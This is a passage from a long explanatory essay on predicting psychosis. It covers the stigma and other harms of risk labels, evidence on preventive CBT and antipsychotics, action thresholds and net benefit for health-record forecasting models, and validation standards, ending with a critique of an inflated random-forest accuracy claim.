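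So there is no direct evidence about preventive treatment for someone like the 17-year-old with a flag in her notes, and there is good reason to expect it to help her less than it helped people in the trials. If CBT cuts the risk by a third, treating 100 people of whom 15 would otherwise become psychotic prevents five cases. Treating 100 people with flags like those in the Kaiser study, where fewer than 3% of flagged visits led to a diagnosis, would prevent at most one. Even that assumes the therapy would work equally well for her, but the therapy consists largely of discussing odd experiences, and she may not have any.

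The harms would not shrink in the same way. Olanzapine causes about as much weight gain in a person with a 3% risk of psychosis as in one with a 30% risk. The trials would apply to her only if an interview found that she met the CHR criteria. Even then, they would support therapy for the problems she already has, but not antipsychotics.

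## How can a forecast harm the person it is about?

A forecast can lead other people to think less of the person it is about, change what she expects of her own life, bring her unnecessary care, or reach an employer or insurer. Researchers have studied the stigma far more than the other harms, mostly in patients at specialist clinics for clinical high risk (CHR). Those patients tend to feel more shame about their symptoms than about the CHR label.

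The evidence for the other harms consists mainly of arguments, small interview studies and patients' reported fears. *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in Precision Psychiatry* (Doukas, Galanis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 62 sources about the ethics of predicting mental illness and tailoring treatment to individuals, and only eight were original empirical studies.

### The label or the symptoms?

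Stigma means negative beliefs about a group and the unfair treatment that follows. Someone at clinical high risk (CHR) for psychosis may attract it because she behaves oddly or because a clinician has told her about the risk. If the stigma comes mostly from her symptoms, withholding the label would do little to reduce it.

Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, tried to separate the stigma of being told one is at risk from the stigma of the symptoms. They recruited 150 people aged 12 to 35 from clinics in Boston, New York and Portland, Maine, and focused on the 113 who said they were at risk of psychosis or had been told so. Most had learned they were at risk less than a month earlier. The participants answered the same questions twice, once about being told they were at risk and once about "my symptoms and experiences".

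| Average score (possible range) | About the symptoms | About the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment by others (5 to 25) | 10.0 | 9.7 |

People felt more shame about their symptoms than about the label, but were more secretive about the label. The small difference in unfair treatment between the two could be chance. The team then tested whether either kind of stigma went with lower self-esteem, poorer quality of life or the loss of friends and other supporters. Eight of the nine significant links involved symptoms, though one of these was favourable, since people who kept quiet about their symptoms were more satisfied with their health. The ninth was that people who reported unfair treatment because of the label had lower self-esteem.

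This is the best evidence that the label does less damage than the symptoms, but the comparison makes the label look less harmful in two ways. The symptom questions could cover anything, including the depression or anxiety that more than two-thirds of participants had, while the label questions covered only psychosis risk. Most participants had also been given the label less than a month earlier, so others had had little time to treat them badly because of it. The analysis adjusted for psychotic-type symptoms but not for depression, which could easily cause both shame and low self-esteem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of interviews can't establish cause, and that people who choose to attend a specialist clinic may mind the label less than others would.

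### Relief and worry

Woodberry, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk*, interviewed 54 people before and after a clinician explained their CHR status, on average 19 days apart. Their negative feelings about being at risk became weaker, while their positive feelings did not change. The 24 people who had not heard about the risk before the study reacted much like the 30 who had.

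The drop in negative feelings may have had little to do with the conversation. There was no comparison group, and negative feelings fell further in people who had waited longer between interviews, as we would expect if distress was fading anyway. In the first interview, sixteen people had to imagine their reaction, because nobody had told them they were at risk and they did not think they were. They may have expected the news to feel worse than it did. A trial could settle this by telling half the patients immediately and the other half a few weeks later.

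Answers to the open questions were more mixed. When interviewers asked how it had felt to get the feedback, 30 of the 54 people made only positive comments, but 31 made only negative comments when asked whether it would affect how they saw themselves or how others saw them. One participant said "Now I have a word for it" but worried about ending up in other people's "crazy category". Both before and after the conversation, about two-thirds thought it better not to tell anyone.

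*Stigma of ultra-high risk for psychosis* (Mendonça, Fekih-Romdhane and Loch, 2024) reviews 38 studies, including a Swiss one in which 11 patients described their experience of a CHR service. Several said that friends and family had thought them lazy or had not taken them seriously, and they were glad that someone finally recognised a mental health problem. Van der Gaag and colleagues add that some patients are relieved to learn they are not psychotic.

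Not telling people about their risk doesn't always protect them from the label either. Of the 24 people in the Woodberry study whom nobody had told, eight already thought they were at risk, and four of those believed they already had psychosis or schizophrenia. A clinician who said nothing would have left those four with the more frightening belief that they were already ill, when they were only at risk.

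### What other people think

Most research on public stigma uses short descriptions of fictional people. In one American experiment, 153 psychology students read the same story about an 18-year-old with odd experiences, but the diagnosis at the end varied. Students told he was at high risk of psychosis wanted more distance from him, and were less willing to help him, than students told he had depression or anxiety. Their attitudes were about as negative as those of students told he had schizophrenia. Telling students that only about 35% of people at high risk become psychotic reduced some of the stigma.

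There were only about 30 students per version, and other studies had different results. In an experiment with 96 undergraduates, neither the high-risk label nor the schizophrenia label increased stigma. In other surveys, people judged schizophrenia most harshly, with high risk somewhere in the middle. The review by Mendonça and colleagues does not settle the question, since it describes the high-risk label as less stigmatised than other mental disorders in one place and more stigmatised than non-psychotic disorders in another.

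Van der Gaag and colleagues say they know of no study in which at-risk status attracted more stigma than any other disorder. The experiment with 153 students seems to contradict them, unless they mean only that no study has found it to be the most stigmatised condition. What students say about an imaginary classmate is weak evidence of how they would treat a real one.

### When people turn the stigma on themselves

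Self-stigma means applying these negative beliefs to oneself. Mendonça and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which people at CHR had about as much self-stigma as people with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder. Self-stigma therefore doesn't seem to depend on a schizophrenia diagnosis, but a study like this can't show whether the CHR label caused it.

A research programme in Zurich studied "stigma stress", the feeling that the threat from stigma is more than one can cope with. *Well-Being Among Persons at Risk of Psychosis* (Rüsch, Corrigan and colleagues, 2014) examined young people at risk of psychosis or bipolar disorder. Those who felt more shame, expected more public prejudice or saw themselves as mentally ill had more stigma stress, which was associated with lower well-being. In later work from the same programme, people who developed schizophrenia within a year had reported more stigma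 stress at the start. A forecast might therefore slightly raise the risk it describes.

A simpler explanation is suspiciousness, which was one of the strongest predictors of psychosis in the North American risk calculator. Suspicious people are likely to expect rejection, so people closest to psychosis might report the most stigma stress even if stigma did not contribute to psychosis. The Zurich group also found that stigma stress had risen in people who became suicidal over the year, but there were only five of them.

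Stigma can also drive people away from care. According to Mendonça and colleagues, 19% of CHR patients in one study broke off contact with the service, about half of them for reasons related to stigma. In another study, however, the amount of prejudice young people perceived was unrelated to their attitudes to seeking help.

The only randomised evidence on self-stigma comes from the EDIE-2 trial of cognitive therapy. Some had worried that therapy might increase self-stigma by treating unusual experiences as a problem. Patients who had therapy came to see their experiences as slightly more socially acceptable than the control group did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both groups knew they were in a study of people at risk, so the trial tested the effect of therapy, not the effect of being told they were at risk.

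### Which name do patients prefer?

Andrea Polari and colleagues in Melbourne asked young people who had experienced mental illness to suggest new names for the at-risk state. They then asked 46 patients, 24 carers and 52 clinicians to rate these names and the existing ones. The favourites were "pre-diagnosis stage", "potential of developing a mental illness" and the existing term "at-risk mental state". People liked "ultra-high risk" and "attenuated psychosis syndrome" least and thought they carried the most stigma. In Japan, a translation of "at-risk mental state" that used *kokoro*, a word for the mind or heart, was more popular than one that used the Japanese word for psychosis.

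Clinicians may worry about the names more than patients do. Mendonça and colleagues report that only a minority of patients in one study found the terms stigmatising or wanted to change them, while staff at early intervention services thought the terms carried more stigma. Patients in other studies wanted a name that made clear the risk was uncertain and could pass. Alison Yung and others have advised against "prodromal" because it implies that psychosis will follow.

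A gentler name may also be less informative. "Potential of developing a mental illness" describes almost everybody, and a patient who hears it may not realise that her clinicians are thinking about psychosis. None of these surveys tested whether people feel less stigma after hearing a preferred term.

### Plans and expectations

A forecast might also lead a girl to give up on university, or her parents to stop encouraging her to go. Fusar-Poli, Manchia and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations for precision psychiatry*, ask what a risk assessment would mean for someone's studies, work and plans to have children. They also warn that telling people their estimated risk may change their behaviour, which may in turn change the risk. They do not measure how often such changes happen.

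The Woodberry interviews come closest to measuring this harm. Most participants expected the news to affect how they saw themselves or how others saw them, but the researchers did not follow them to see whether anyone left a course or turned down a job. Mendonça and colleagues describe one young woman who believed that her brain was damaged and that she would become psychotic. Her confidence in that belief fell from 80% at the start of CBT to 30% at the end. Even 30% would be a slightly high estimate of a typical CHR patient's risk over three years.

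Research on families has mostly been about stigma, not expectations. In one interview study, 12 parents of teenagers at CHR said they wanted to challenge stigma while protecting their child's privacy, which made some of them wary of family groups. Families of people who had recently become psychotic reported more stigma than families of people at risk, but that comparison included only 11 families in one group and nine in the other.

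The harm from lowered expectations would be hard to detect because it can look like illness. Suppose the girl's parents respond to a forecast by letting her drop her hardest subjects and stay at home. Her social life shrinks and her marks fall. Declining functioning is part of the CHR criteria and of several forecasting models, so her next assessment could show a higher risk. Everyone might then conclude that the first forecast was right.

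### Unneeded care

Most people with a positive forecast never become psychotic, so most of the preventive care given after a positive forecast cannot prevent psychosis. Some of it still helps with problems people already have, but it takes time. For example, a pupil who attended the PREVENT trial's 30 CBT sessions during school hours could miss part of 30 school days. Van der Gaag and colleagues say that therapists should encourage patients to stay in school or work, because dropping out makes recovery harder, and that staff should visit the school or workplace if necessary.

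The evidence that people at CHR receive antipsychotics is much firmer. At OASIS, the South London clinic, 39% did, although English guidelines advise against using the drugs to prevent psychosis. Some of the prescriptions may have been for severe symptoms, so we can't tell how many went against the guidelines. We also can't tell how many of these patients would have received the drugs without the CHR label. Comparing similar patients with and without the label would help answer that question, which matters because the drugs have side effects.

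Health-record models could also lead to unneeded care if their flags raise patients' later scores. In the Kaiser model, the word "psychiatrist" in a patient's notes tends to raise the score. If a flag leads a family doctor to refer the 17-year-old to a psychiatrist, the referral adds that word to her notes, and her next score may go up even though nothing about her has changed. Doukas and colleagues describe a related problem, in which doctors' responses to a model's predictions distort its later risk estimates.

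### Insurers, employers, schools and courts

Outside the clinic, a forecast could harm someone if an insurer used it to raise her premiums, an employer used it to reject her or a judge counted it against her in a custody case. Fusar-Poli and colleagues include data leaks and the involvement of organisations outside healthcare among the risks of psychiatric prediction. The only finding about employers and people at clinical high risk of psychosis in the Mendonça review is that patients in one study worried about telling employers if a genetic test showed a higher risk of schizophrenia. This is evidence that people fear misuse, but not of how often misuse happens.

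Other people can learn of a forecast in several ways. An insurer would see the DSM-5 code for attenuated psychosis syndrome if a clinician used it on a bill. An immigration officer or a family court that obtained someone's medical records could find an old flag without knowing that it had expired or that most such flags are wrong. A school might hear about a forecast from a worried parent and start treating ordinary teenage behaviour as a warning sign.

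The number of cases would be hard to establish, because rejected job applicants seldom learn the reason. Legal protection depends on where people live. Patients' main defence seems to be secrecy, since most participants in the Woodberry study thought it better not to tell people about their risk. Secrecy works only while patients control who knows, and they can't decide who reads a score in their health records.

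### The harm of leaving people alone

Not making a forecast can also harm people, mainly by delaying treatment for those who become psychotic. According to a Spanish-led trial protocol, *Application of the unified protocol for the transdiagnostic treatment*, there is "highly suggestive" evidence that people who go longer between their first psychotic symptoms and the start of treatment (the duration of untreated psychosis) later have more severe symptoms and a lower chance of remission.

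But people who wait longer for treatment differ from people who get help quickly. Psychosis that starts suddenly, with obvious delusions, may bring someone to hospital within days. Families may take a long time to notice psychosis that develops gradually over years of withdrawal, and this kind may be harder to treat however early treatment starts. Having few friends or relatives to raise the alarm may also both delay treatment and hinder recovery.

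The timing of assessments can also make delayed treatment look more harmful than it is. Suppose two people become psychotic on the same day, one starts treatment after one month and the other after 13, and researchers assess each a year into treatment. The first is then 13 months into the illness and the second 25. If psychosis tends to get worse over its first few years, the second person will look worse off even if the delay did no damage.

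It would be unethical to assign people with psychosis to wait for treatment, so the best available test of whether delay causes harm would be to compare outcomes in regions with and without programmes to shorten it. Delay plausibly does some harm, but its link with poor outcomes is better established than the cause of that link. Untreated psychosis is also frightening and can be dangerous, which is a good reason to treat people quickly whatever the effect on long-term outcomes.

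A forecast shortens the delay before treatment only if someone stays in touch with the patient or the patient knows when to seek help. The people with the most to gain may be those who are already psychotic when a model flags them, as some patients in the Kaiser study probably were.

### Does the clinic evidence apply to a flag?

The studies of stigma at CHR clinics are a poor guide to how a forecast would affect the 17-year-old, who never asked anyone to assess her for psychosis. Even the 24 people in the Woodberry study who had not heard about their risk were at the clinic because someone had been concerned about possible psychosis.

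Yang and colleagues found that the symptoms caused more shame than the label did, but the girl has no known psychotic symptoms. She may already feel some shame about her anxiety, but any stigma connected with psychosis would be new to her and would come from the flag. She also would not feel the relief that some clinic patients described, because she has no puzzling experiences for the forecast to explain. Doukas and colleagues argue that whether a prediction increases or reduces stigma depends on how clinicians present it and whether they can offer useful help. A family doctor with ten minutes and a score on a screen is poorly equipped to present it well or to offer that help.

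Some differences work in her favour. She isn't behaving in ways that would make classmates avoid her, and other people need not find out about the flag unless she or someone with access to her records tells them. Her doctor could also invite her back to talk about her anxiety and ask about unusual experiences, without presenting the score as a verdict on her future. If the conversation uncovered symptoms, a specialist could assess her, and the clinic studies would be more relevant to her.

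Giving the number could also help. In the experiment with students, people were less wary of someone at high risk when told that the odds were about one in three. The girl's odds are below 3% for the next year, which might reassure her and her parents much more if the doctor tells them. If they hear only "flag" or "high risk", they could easily imagine something closer to a diagnosis.

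## How likely must illness be before it is right to act?

The answer depends on what the doctor intends to do. A 2 or 3% risk of psychosis may be enough to justify an extra appointment. The risk should be higher before a doctor offers therapy, unless the person wants it for problems she already has. No current forecast is a good reason to prescribe an antipsychotic.

### What a flag means in primary care

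The Kaiser Permanente model ranks patients well. Marafino and colleagues built it on four-fifths of their patients, and on the rest its AUC was 0.827. A version that used only basic facts, such as age, sex, ethnicity and the type of appointment, had an AUC of 0.610, so most of the model's predictive power comes from the words in two years of notes. But a diagnosis followed only 0.19% of visits, which kept the PPV below 3% at every specificity from 70% to 99%.

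To see what that means for a doctor, we need the model's sensitivity at 99% specificity, and the published figures imply it. In one simulation with 128 non-cases for every case, the PPV was 10%. At 99% specificity, 128 non-cases produce 1.28 false flags, so the model must have flagged about 14% of the cases for one flag in ten to be right. At the real base rate, 100,000 visits would then look like this:

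| | Diagnosis within a year | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 998 | 1,025 |
| Not flagged | 163 | 98,812 | 98,975 |
| Total | 190 | 99,810 | 100,000 |

About one flag in 38 is right, which is a PPV of 2.6%. Marafino and colleagues worry about the burden of alerts on clinicians, but at this setting it would be modest, at roughly 16 flags a day across the whole health system. The bigger problems are that the model misses six in seven of the visits it is meant to catch and that a flag is such weak evidence about the person who gets one. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of those visits but make each flag much weaker evidence. At 70% specificity, the team's figures imply that the model would catch about 139 of the 190 visits, a sensitivity of about 73%, but also flag 30,000 others, nearly one visit in three. These are counts of visits, so a patient who comes in five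 times can get five flags.

Now suppose a diagnosis followed 20% of visits, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Among 100,000 visits there would be 2,800 true flags and 800 false ones, so the PPV would be 78%.

A real clinic with a 20% base rate would not get 78%, though, because its patients would be different. The Kaiser simulations raised the base rate by adding cases, but the non-cases were still ordinary primary care patients, few of whom have "psychiatrist" or "hallucination" in their notes. In a specialist clinic, people who never become psychotic have those words in their notes too, so specificity would fall. *Predictive validity of psychosis risk models when applied to adolescent psychiatric patients* reports a test of existing models on teenagers in psychiatric care, who were followed for seven years through national registers. The AUCs ranged from 0.51, which is about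 chance, to 0.82, and the models were less accurate than in the groups used to build them.

Marafino and colleagues conclude that a model like theirs should be used as a second step, after some other sign of risk, in groups where psychosis is more common, such as patients whose doctor is already concerned. That seems right, but someone would have to measure the model's accuracy again in each such group.

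### From harms and benefits to a threshold

Whether 2.6% is too low depends on what the flag leads to. Suppose that acting on someone who would otherwise fall ill brings a benefit B, and that acting on someone who would have stayed well does a harm H. If the probability of illness is p, the average gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)H

Acting is worthwhile if this is above zero. It is exactly zero when

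H / B = p / (1 − p)

The action threshold is the value of p that satisfies this equation. The threshold is 10% if the harm is a ninth of the benefit, because 0.1/0.9 is 1/9. It is 5% if the harm is a nineteenth of the benefit, and 50% if the two are equal.

Most doctors can say how many people they would treat needlessly to help one, though few think in terms of B and H. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers*, give the example of a urologist who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This treats the harm of nine needless biopsies as equal to the benefit of finding one cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. The urologist would not set the threshold below 5%, because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, or above 20%, because few patients with a higher risk would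 refuse a biopsy.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it something equally bad, such as a stroke. For someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a one-point risk of equal harm, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. In general, the threshold is the harm to each person treated divided by the proportional reduction in risk.

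None of this works unless the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model's predictions were all divided by ten, its AUC would be the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told 4% and turn down the biopsy. The Kaiser model's error is milder, but its predicted risks were too low across most of the range, and several standard corrections made little difference. Marafino and colleagues suggest sorting patients into green, yellow and red zones, but acknowledge that this would need reliable probabilities.

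The equation published in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* is probably missing a minus sign on its constant, which is negative in the study's alternative versions. As printed, the equation gives a typical patient in the study, with scores of 4 for thought content, 2 for disorganised speech and 51 for functioning, a 96% chance of psychosis within a year. Restoring the sign lowers this to about 4%, which is still well below the 12% of people in the data who became psychotic. The output is not fit to compare with a threshold until the study team corrects the equation.

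### Net benefit

Once we have a threshold, we can ask whether using a model does more good than treating everyone alike. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with each false positive weighted by the harm-to-benefit ratio at the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and n is the number of people or appointments. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 3 per 1,000 is equivalent to finding three future patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures of a medical model's performance and includes a measure of this kind among the few that researchers should always report.

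The Danish joint model uses psychiatric patients' notes to forecast schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Of every 1,000 outpatient appointments, about 56 were followed by one of the two diagnoses within five years. The model flagged 40 appointments, of which 5.2 were among those 56 and 34.8 were not. A clinic could act on only the flagged appointments, on all 1,000, or on none. The table gives the net benefit of each option per 1,000 appointments.

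| Threshold | Weight of a false positive | Act on the flags | Act for everyone | Act for no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 1.3 | −48.9 | 0 |
| 15% | 3/17 | −0.9 | −110.6 | 0 |

A 5% threshold suits something easy and harmless, such as a few extra questions about mood and unusual experiences. The average patient's risk is already above 5%, so the clinic should ask everyone and doesn't need the flags. At 10%, acting on the flags is better than acting on everyone or no one. At 15%, acting on them does slightly more harm than good, so the clinic should leave people alone.

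Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that two familiar numbers explain this pattern. Acting on a model's flags is better than doing nothing if the PPV is above the threshold, and better than acting for everyone if the risk among the people it did not flag is below the threshold. The Danish model's PPV is 13.0%. Among unflagged appointments, 50.8 in 960, or 5.3%, still preceded a diagnosis. The flags are therefore useful only for responses with a threshold between 5.3% and 13%. The same calculation works for other forecasts:

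| Forecast | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser model at 99% specificity | 2.6% | Under 0.2% | 1 year |
| Danish joint model | 13.0% | 5.3% | 5 years |
| Danish schizophrenia model | 10.8% | 1.9% | 5 years |
| CHR interviews, pooled | 19.7% | 1.5% | About 3 years |

Each row gives the range of thresholds for which that forecast is worth having. The CHR interviews have the widest range, and the Kaiser flag is useful only for actions worth taking at a risk of 2.6% or less. The forecasts cover different periods, so the rows are not strictly comparable. A 10% risk over one year is a stronger reason to act now than a 10% risk over five years.

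The Danish figures come from a single cutoff that flagged the top 4% of appointments. At the 5% threshold, the model might have done better than asking everyone if it had used a looser cutoff. Hoessly cites earlier work showing that, on average, a well-calibrated model never does worse than treating everyone or no one if the clinic flags people at the same threshold it uses for acting.

Running the model also takes staff time and can reduce patients' privacy and trust. Vickers and colleagues account for such burdens by asking how many people a doctor would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. If the answer is 30 scans, they subtract 1/30 from the net benefit per person. At the 10% threshold, the Danish model's net benefit is 1.3 per 1,000 appointments, equivalent to one true positive for every 750. If the burdens of scoring 750 appointments outweigh the benefit of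 one true positive, the model isn't worth using. A model that also needed a brain scan would have to have a much higher net benefit.

### How many people must have therapy to prevent one case?

The Danish example is based on the assumption that acting on a true positive helps. The best estimate of how much CBT helps is the 12-month odds ratio of 0.64 from Minichino and colleagues.

*Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* puts the risk of psychosis within a year at about 18% for people at clinical high risk (CHR), which is odds of 0.220 (0.18/0.82). CBT multiplies those odds by 0.64, giving 0.140, or a risk of 12.3%. This is a reduction of 5.7 percentage points, so about 18 people (1/0.057) need CBT to prevent one case. For people with a flag like the Kaiser model's, whose risk is 2.6%, the reduction is 0.9 points and the number needed to treat is about 109.

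| Risk without CBT | Best estimate (0.64) | Favourable limit (0.39) | Unfavourable limit (1.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 18 | 10 | One extra case per 114 people treated |
| 2.6% | 109 | 64 | One extra case per 660 people treated |

The last two columns use the ends of the 95% confidence interval. The interval also includes the possibility that CBT prevents no cases, however many patients are treated. So 18 and 109 are reasonable best guesses, but a health service should not treat them as certain when it budgets.

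The starting risk of 18% may also be too high. In the study that quotes it, 12% of participants became psychotic within a year, and at that risk the number needed to treat is about 25. The figure of 109 also assumes that the odds ratio is the same at low risk as at high risk, and that therapy for odd experiences works for people who may have none. Nobody has tested the second assumption. All these numbers could be lower for people who would otherwise get no care, since the trials' control groups got some.

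If each person received a course of 30 sessions, as in the PREVENT trial, preventing one case would take about 540 sessions among people at clinical high risk and about 3,300 among flagged people.

### Different responses need different thresholds

We can now estimate thresholds for the things a doctor might do, although the harms in these calculations are guesses.

Watching a patient more closely is justified at a lower probability of illness than any other action. If the doctor only brings the patient back sooner, the patient loses a little time, and the doctor may catch psychosis in its first weeks. The Kaiser flags could be useful for this, especially since some of the people they correctly identify are probably already ill.

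The next step up, a conversation about unusual experiences, is more intrusive. At a PPV of 2.6%, the doctor would have it with 37 people who will not be diagnosed within the year for every one who will. That may well be justified if the doctor asks tactfully, during an appointment about something else.

A specialist interview would also change the flagged patients' estimated risk. If the CHR interview had its usual sensitivity and specificity in this group, the risk would rise from 2.6% to about 6% for those who met the criteria and fall to about 0.3% for those who did not. The Danish researchers proposed a similar sequence, in which a flag would lead to a focused diagnostic interview at the next appointment. If the interview found no symptoms, staff would switch off the model for that patient for a long time.

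The rule from the heart drug example also applies to CBT, which is estimated to cut the risk of psychosis by about 32%. Suppose a full course, with its travel, missed school and unwelcome subject matter, is a fiftieth as bad as a first episode of psychosis. The threshold is then 0.02 divided by 0.32, or about 6%, which a typical CHR patient far exceeds but the 17-year-old with a flag falls well short of. If therapy is only half as burdensome, the threshold drops to about 3%, which is close to her risk, but this still assumes the therapy would work for her.

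If the sessions make a distressed patient feel better now, they have no net burden. They are then worth having whatever the patient's risk of psychosis, so the forecast does not affect the decision.

An antipsychotic is the hardest response to justify. At the pooled odds ratio of 0.87, it would cut an 18% risk by only about a ninth, and 51 people would have to take it to prevent one case. If a year of weight gain and other side effects is a tenth as bad as a first episode, the drug does more good than harm only when the risk is above 90%. No forecast of psychosis gets near that threshold, and even the best PRONIA model had a PPV of only 44%. The odds ratio's confidence interval is very wide, however. At its favourable end the threshold would be about 16%, and at the other end the drug would raise the risk of psychosis. With the benefit this uncertain, a doctor has a poor reason to give the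 drug to someone who is not ill.

Some researchers already set more than one threshold for a single model. *Predicting treatment resistance from first-episode psychosis using routinely collected clinical information* forecasts whether ordinary antipsychotics will fail people who are already psychotic. Before looking at the results, the team chose a threshold of 50% for starting clozapine, a drug with rare but serious risks, and 10% for close monitoring. The 50% threshold implies that needless clozapine does as much harm as early clozapine does good, and the 10% threshold implies that needless monitoring does a ninth as much harm as useful monitoring does good. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* proposes something similar for CHR clinics, with regular monitoring for people at low risk and more intensive support for people at high risk.

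### Who should choose the weights?

Setting a threshold means judging how bad one outcome is compared with another. The dispute over adding psychosis risk to DSM-5 was partly about this judgement. The National Alliance on Mental Illness was in effect proposing two thresholds, a low one for help and a high one for antipsychotics.

Vickers and colleagues think that, for research, a clinician can set the range of reasonable thresholds without consulting patients directly, as long as the range allows for differences in what patients want. That is fair for prostate biopsies, because urologists have discussed them with thousands of men. But doctors have hardly any experience of telling people that a forecast has flagged them as at risk of psychosis, and they may misjudge how patients feel about it, as some seem to have done with the names for the at-risk state. Patients also have their own views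 of the treatments, and those in the PREVENT trial preferred CBT to the antipsychotic by more than three to one.

*Development and Validation of a Nonremission Risk Prediction Model in First-Episode Psychosis* notes that thresholds vary between clinicians and between patients. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)*, which concerns weight and blood-sugar problems in people with psychosis, recommends doing an economic evaluation, consulting the people affected, and allowing for local differences.

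A health service has to choose the cutoff for flagging people before it can ask any particular patient what she would prefer, because the program scores everyone. It should choose the cutoff with people who have been through psychosis, people who were told they were at risk and stayed well, and whoever pays. What happens after a flag is a separate decision, and the flagged person can make most of it herself. If she dislikes medical attention, she may want a higher likelihood of illness than the service's cutoff before she accepts another appointment, and her doctor can respect that.

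Whoever chooses the threshold should do it before seeing how the model performs. Vickers and colleagues describe a common mistake in which researchers find the range of thresholds where their model does well and then recommend acting in that range. With the Danish model, this would mean noticing that its flags are useful between 5.3% and 13% and therefore declaring 10% the right threshold. If sensible people would choose anything from 5% to 15% for the response, the value of the flags is unproven, because a simpler policy does better at each end of that range.

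### Can a group's frequency justify acting on one person?

Minichino and colleagues say that the CHR interviews have excellent prognostic accuracy, "at least in terms of group-level predictions". That qualification raises a common objection to acting on such forecasts. Even if 20% of a group become psychotic, the 17-year-old will either fall ill or not, so it can seem wrong to do something to her because of what happened to other people.

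One reply is that leaving her alone relies on the same kind of evidence. A doctor who ignores the flag does so because about 97 in 100 people like her will not receive a diagnosis within the year. Vickers and colleagues compare such decisions to choosing a bus route. If one route home takes 30 minutes on average and the other 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, although either could be quicker today. She also has to choose, and the frequency among people like her is the best guide she has, even though it can't show what will happen to her.

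The reply depends on who counts as "people like her". The Kaiser model flags her, but she is also a 17-year-old with anxiety who, as far as anyone knows, has never heard voices, and such people may have a lower risk than 2.6%. The relevant group is people who match her on everything her doctor knows or could easily find out. This is another reason to start with a conversation, since her answers would let her doctor compare her with people more like her.

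Some groups are also too small to give a reliable estimate of risk. Fusar-Poli (2024), in *Individualized pretest risk estimates to guide treatment decisions*, reports that a method developed in London for sorting people by risk before the CHR interview failed when researchers tried it in Switzerland, perhaps because people reach the clinics by different routes. After retraining, the lowest-risk group had a 6.4% chance of psychosis over two years, with a confidence interval from 0 to 23.1%. If the threshold for a treatment were 10%, we would need more data to tell whether that group's risk was above or below it.

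Net benefit subtracts the harm to some people from the benefit to others, which raises a moral problem that more data would not solve. This seems fair if each person would accept the gamble for herself without knowing which group she will be in. Most people would probably accept an extra appointment on those terms. An antipsychotic is a much worse gamble, because everyone who takes it risks side effects and it may prevent nothing.

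## What should a model have shown before anyone acts on it?

Before a clinic acts on a model's forecasts, researchers should have shown that the model works on people from outside the place where it was developed, that its probabilities are accurate for the clinic's own patients, and that patients do better when staff use it. Most research falls well short of this. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of psychiatric prediction models in which most had never been tested on outside data and 94.5% had a high risk of bias.

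The table lists the main tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What researchers do | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Test the model on held-out or resampled parts of the data used to build it | The model has learned accidents of its own data, though this test often misses some of them |
| External validation | Test the finished model on people from another place or study | The model relies on patterns found only in the original group |
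| Calibration in the place of use | Compare predicted and actual rates among the patients the model will score | The model ranks people well but gives the wrong probabilities |
| Net benefit | Weigh true positives against false positives at a threshold chosen in advance | The model is fairly accurate but no more useful than treating everyone or no one |
| Impact trial | Randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the model | Acting on the forecasts doesn't help, or does harm |

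A model that has passed a strong test in one place still needs to pass the weaker tests elsewhere. A trial in London could show that a model helps patients there, but doctors in Shanghai would still need to check that its probabilities are accurate for their own patients.

### The 90% model

In 2023 a psychosis model seemed to have reached the accuracy that doctors would need. *Are We There Yet?* (Smucny, Davidson and Carter, 2023) compared several algorithms on data from 598 people at clinical high risk (CHR), 62 of whom had become psychotic. The data came from NAPLS-3, the successor to the study behind the NAPLS-2 calculator, and each algorithm used the calculator's eight predictors. Logistic regression was right 68% of the time. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, was right 90% of the time, with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96%.

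A program that predicted psychosis for nobody would also have been right 90% of the time. To keep the algorithms from predicting that nobody would become psychotic, the researchers used a method called SMOTE, which adds artificial cases. It takes a real person who became psychotic, finds another with similar scores, and creates a fictional person whose scores fall between theirs.

Tyrone Cannon, who had led the work on the NAPLS-2 calculator, responded in the same journal with *Predicting Conversion to Psychosis Using Machine Learning* (2023). He argued that cross-validation can't rule out overfitting (learning chance patterns in the data), because the model uses all of the data over many rounds. A random forest also searches for combinations of predictors, and 62 cases are too few to represent them. Even if each of the eight predictors could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations,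 and most would not include anyone who became psychotic. Cannon also thought the invented cases made the accuracy figures highly misleading, because the share of future cases in the data was far above the 10 to 15% in a real clinic.

The published percentages support that last objection. Among the 598 real people, a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96% would give a PPV of about 70%. The reported PPV was 92%, which is about what the same sensitivity and specificity would give if 37% of the test group had become psychotic. That is the share after adding four invented cases for every real one. The test data therefore seem to have included invented cases, some of them probably near-copies of people the model had trained on. A random forest is good at recognising near-copies, which may be why it did so much better than logistic regression.

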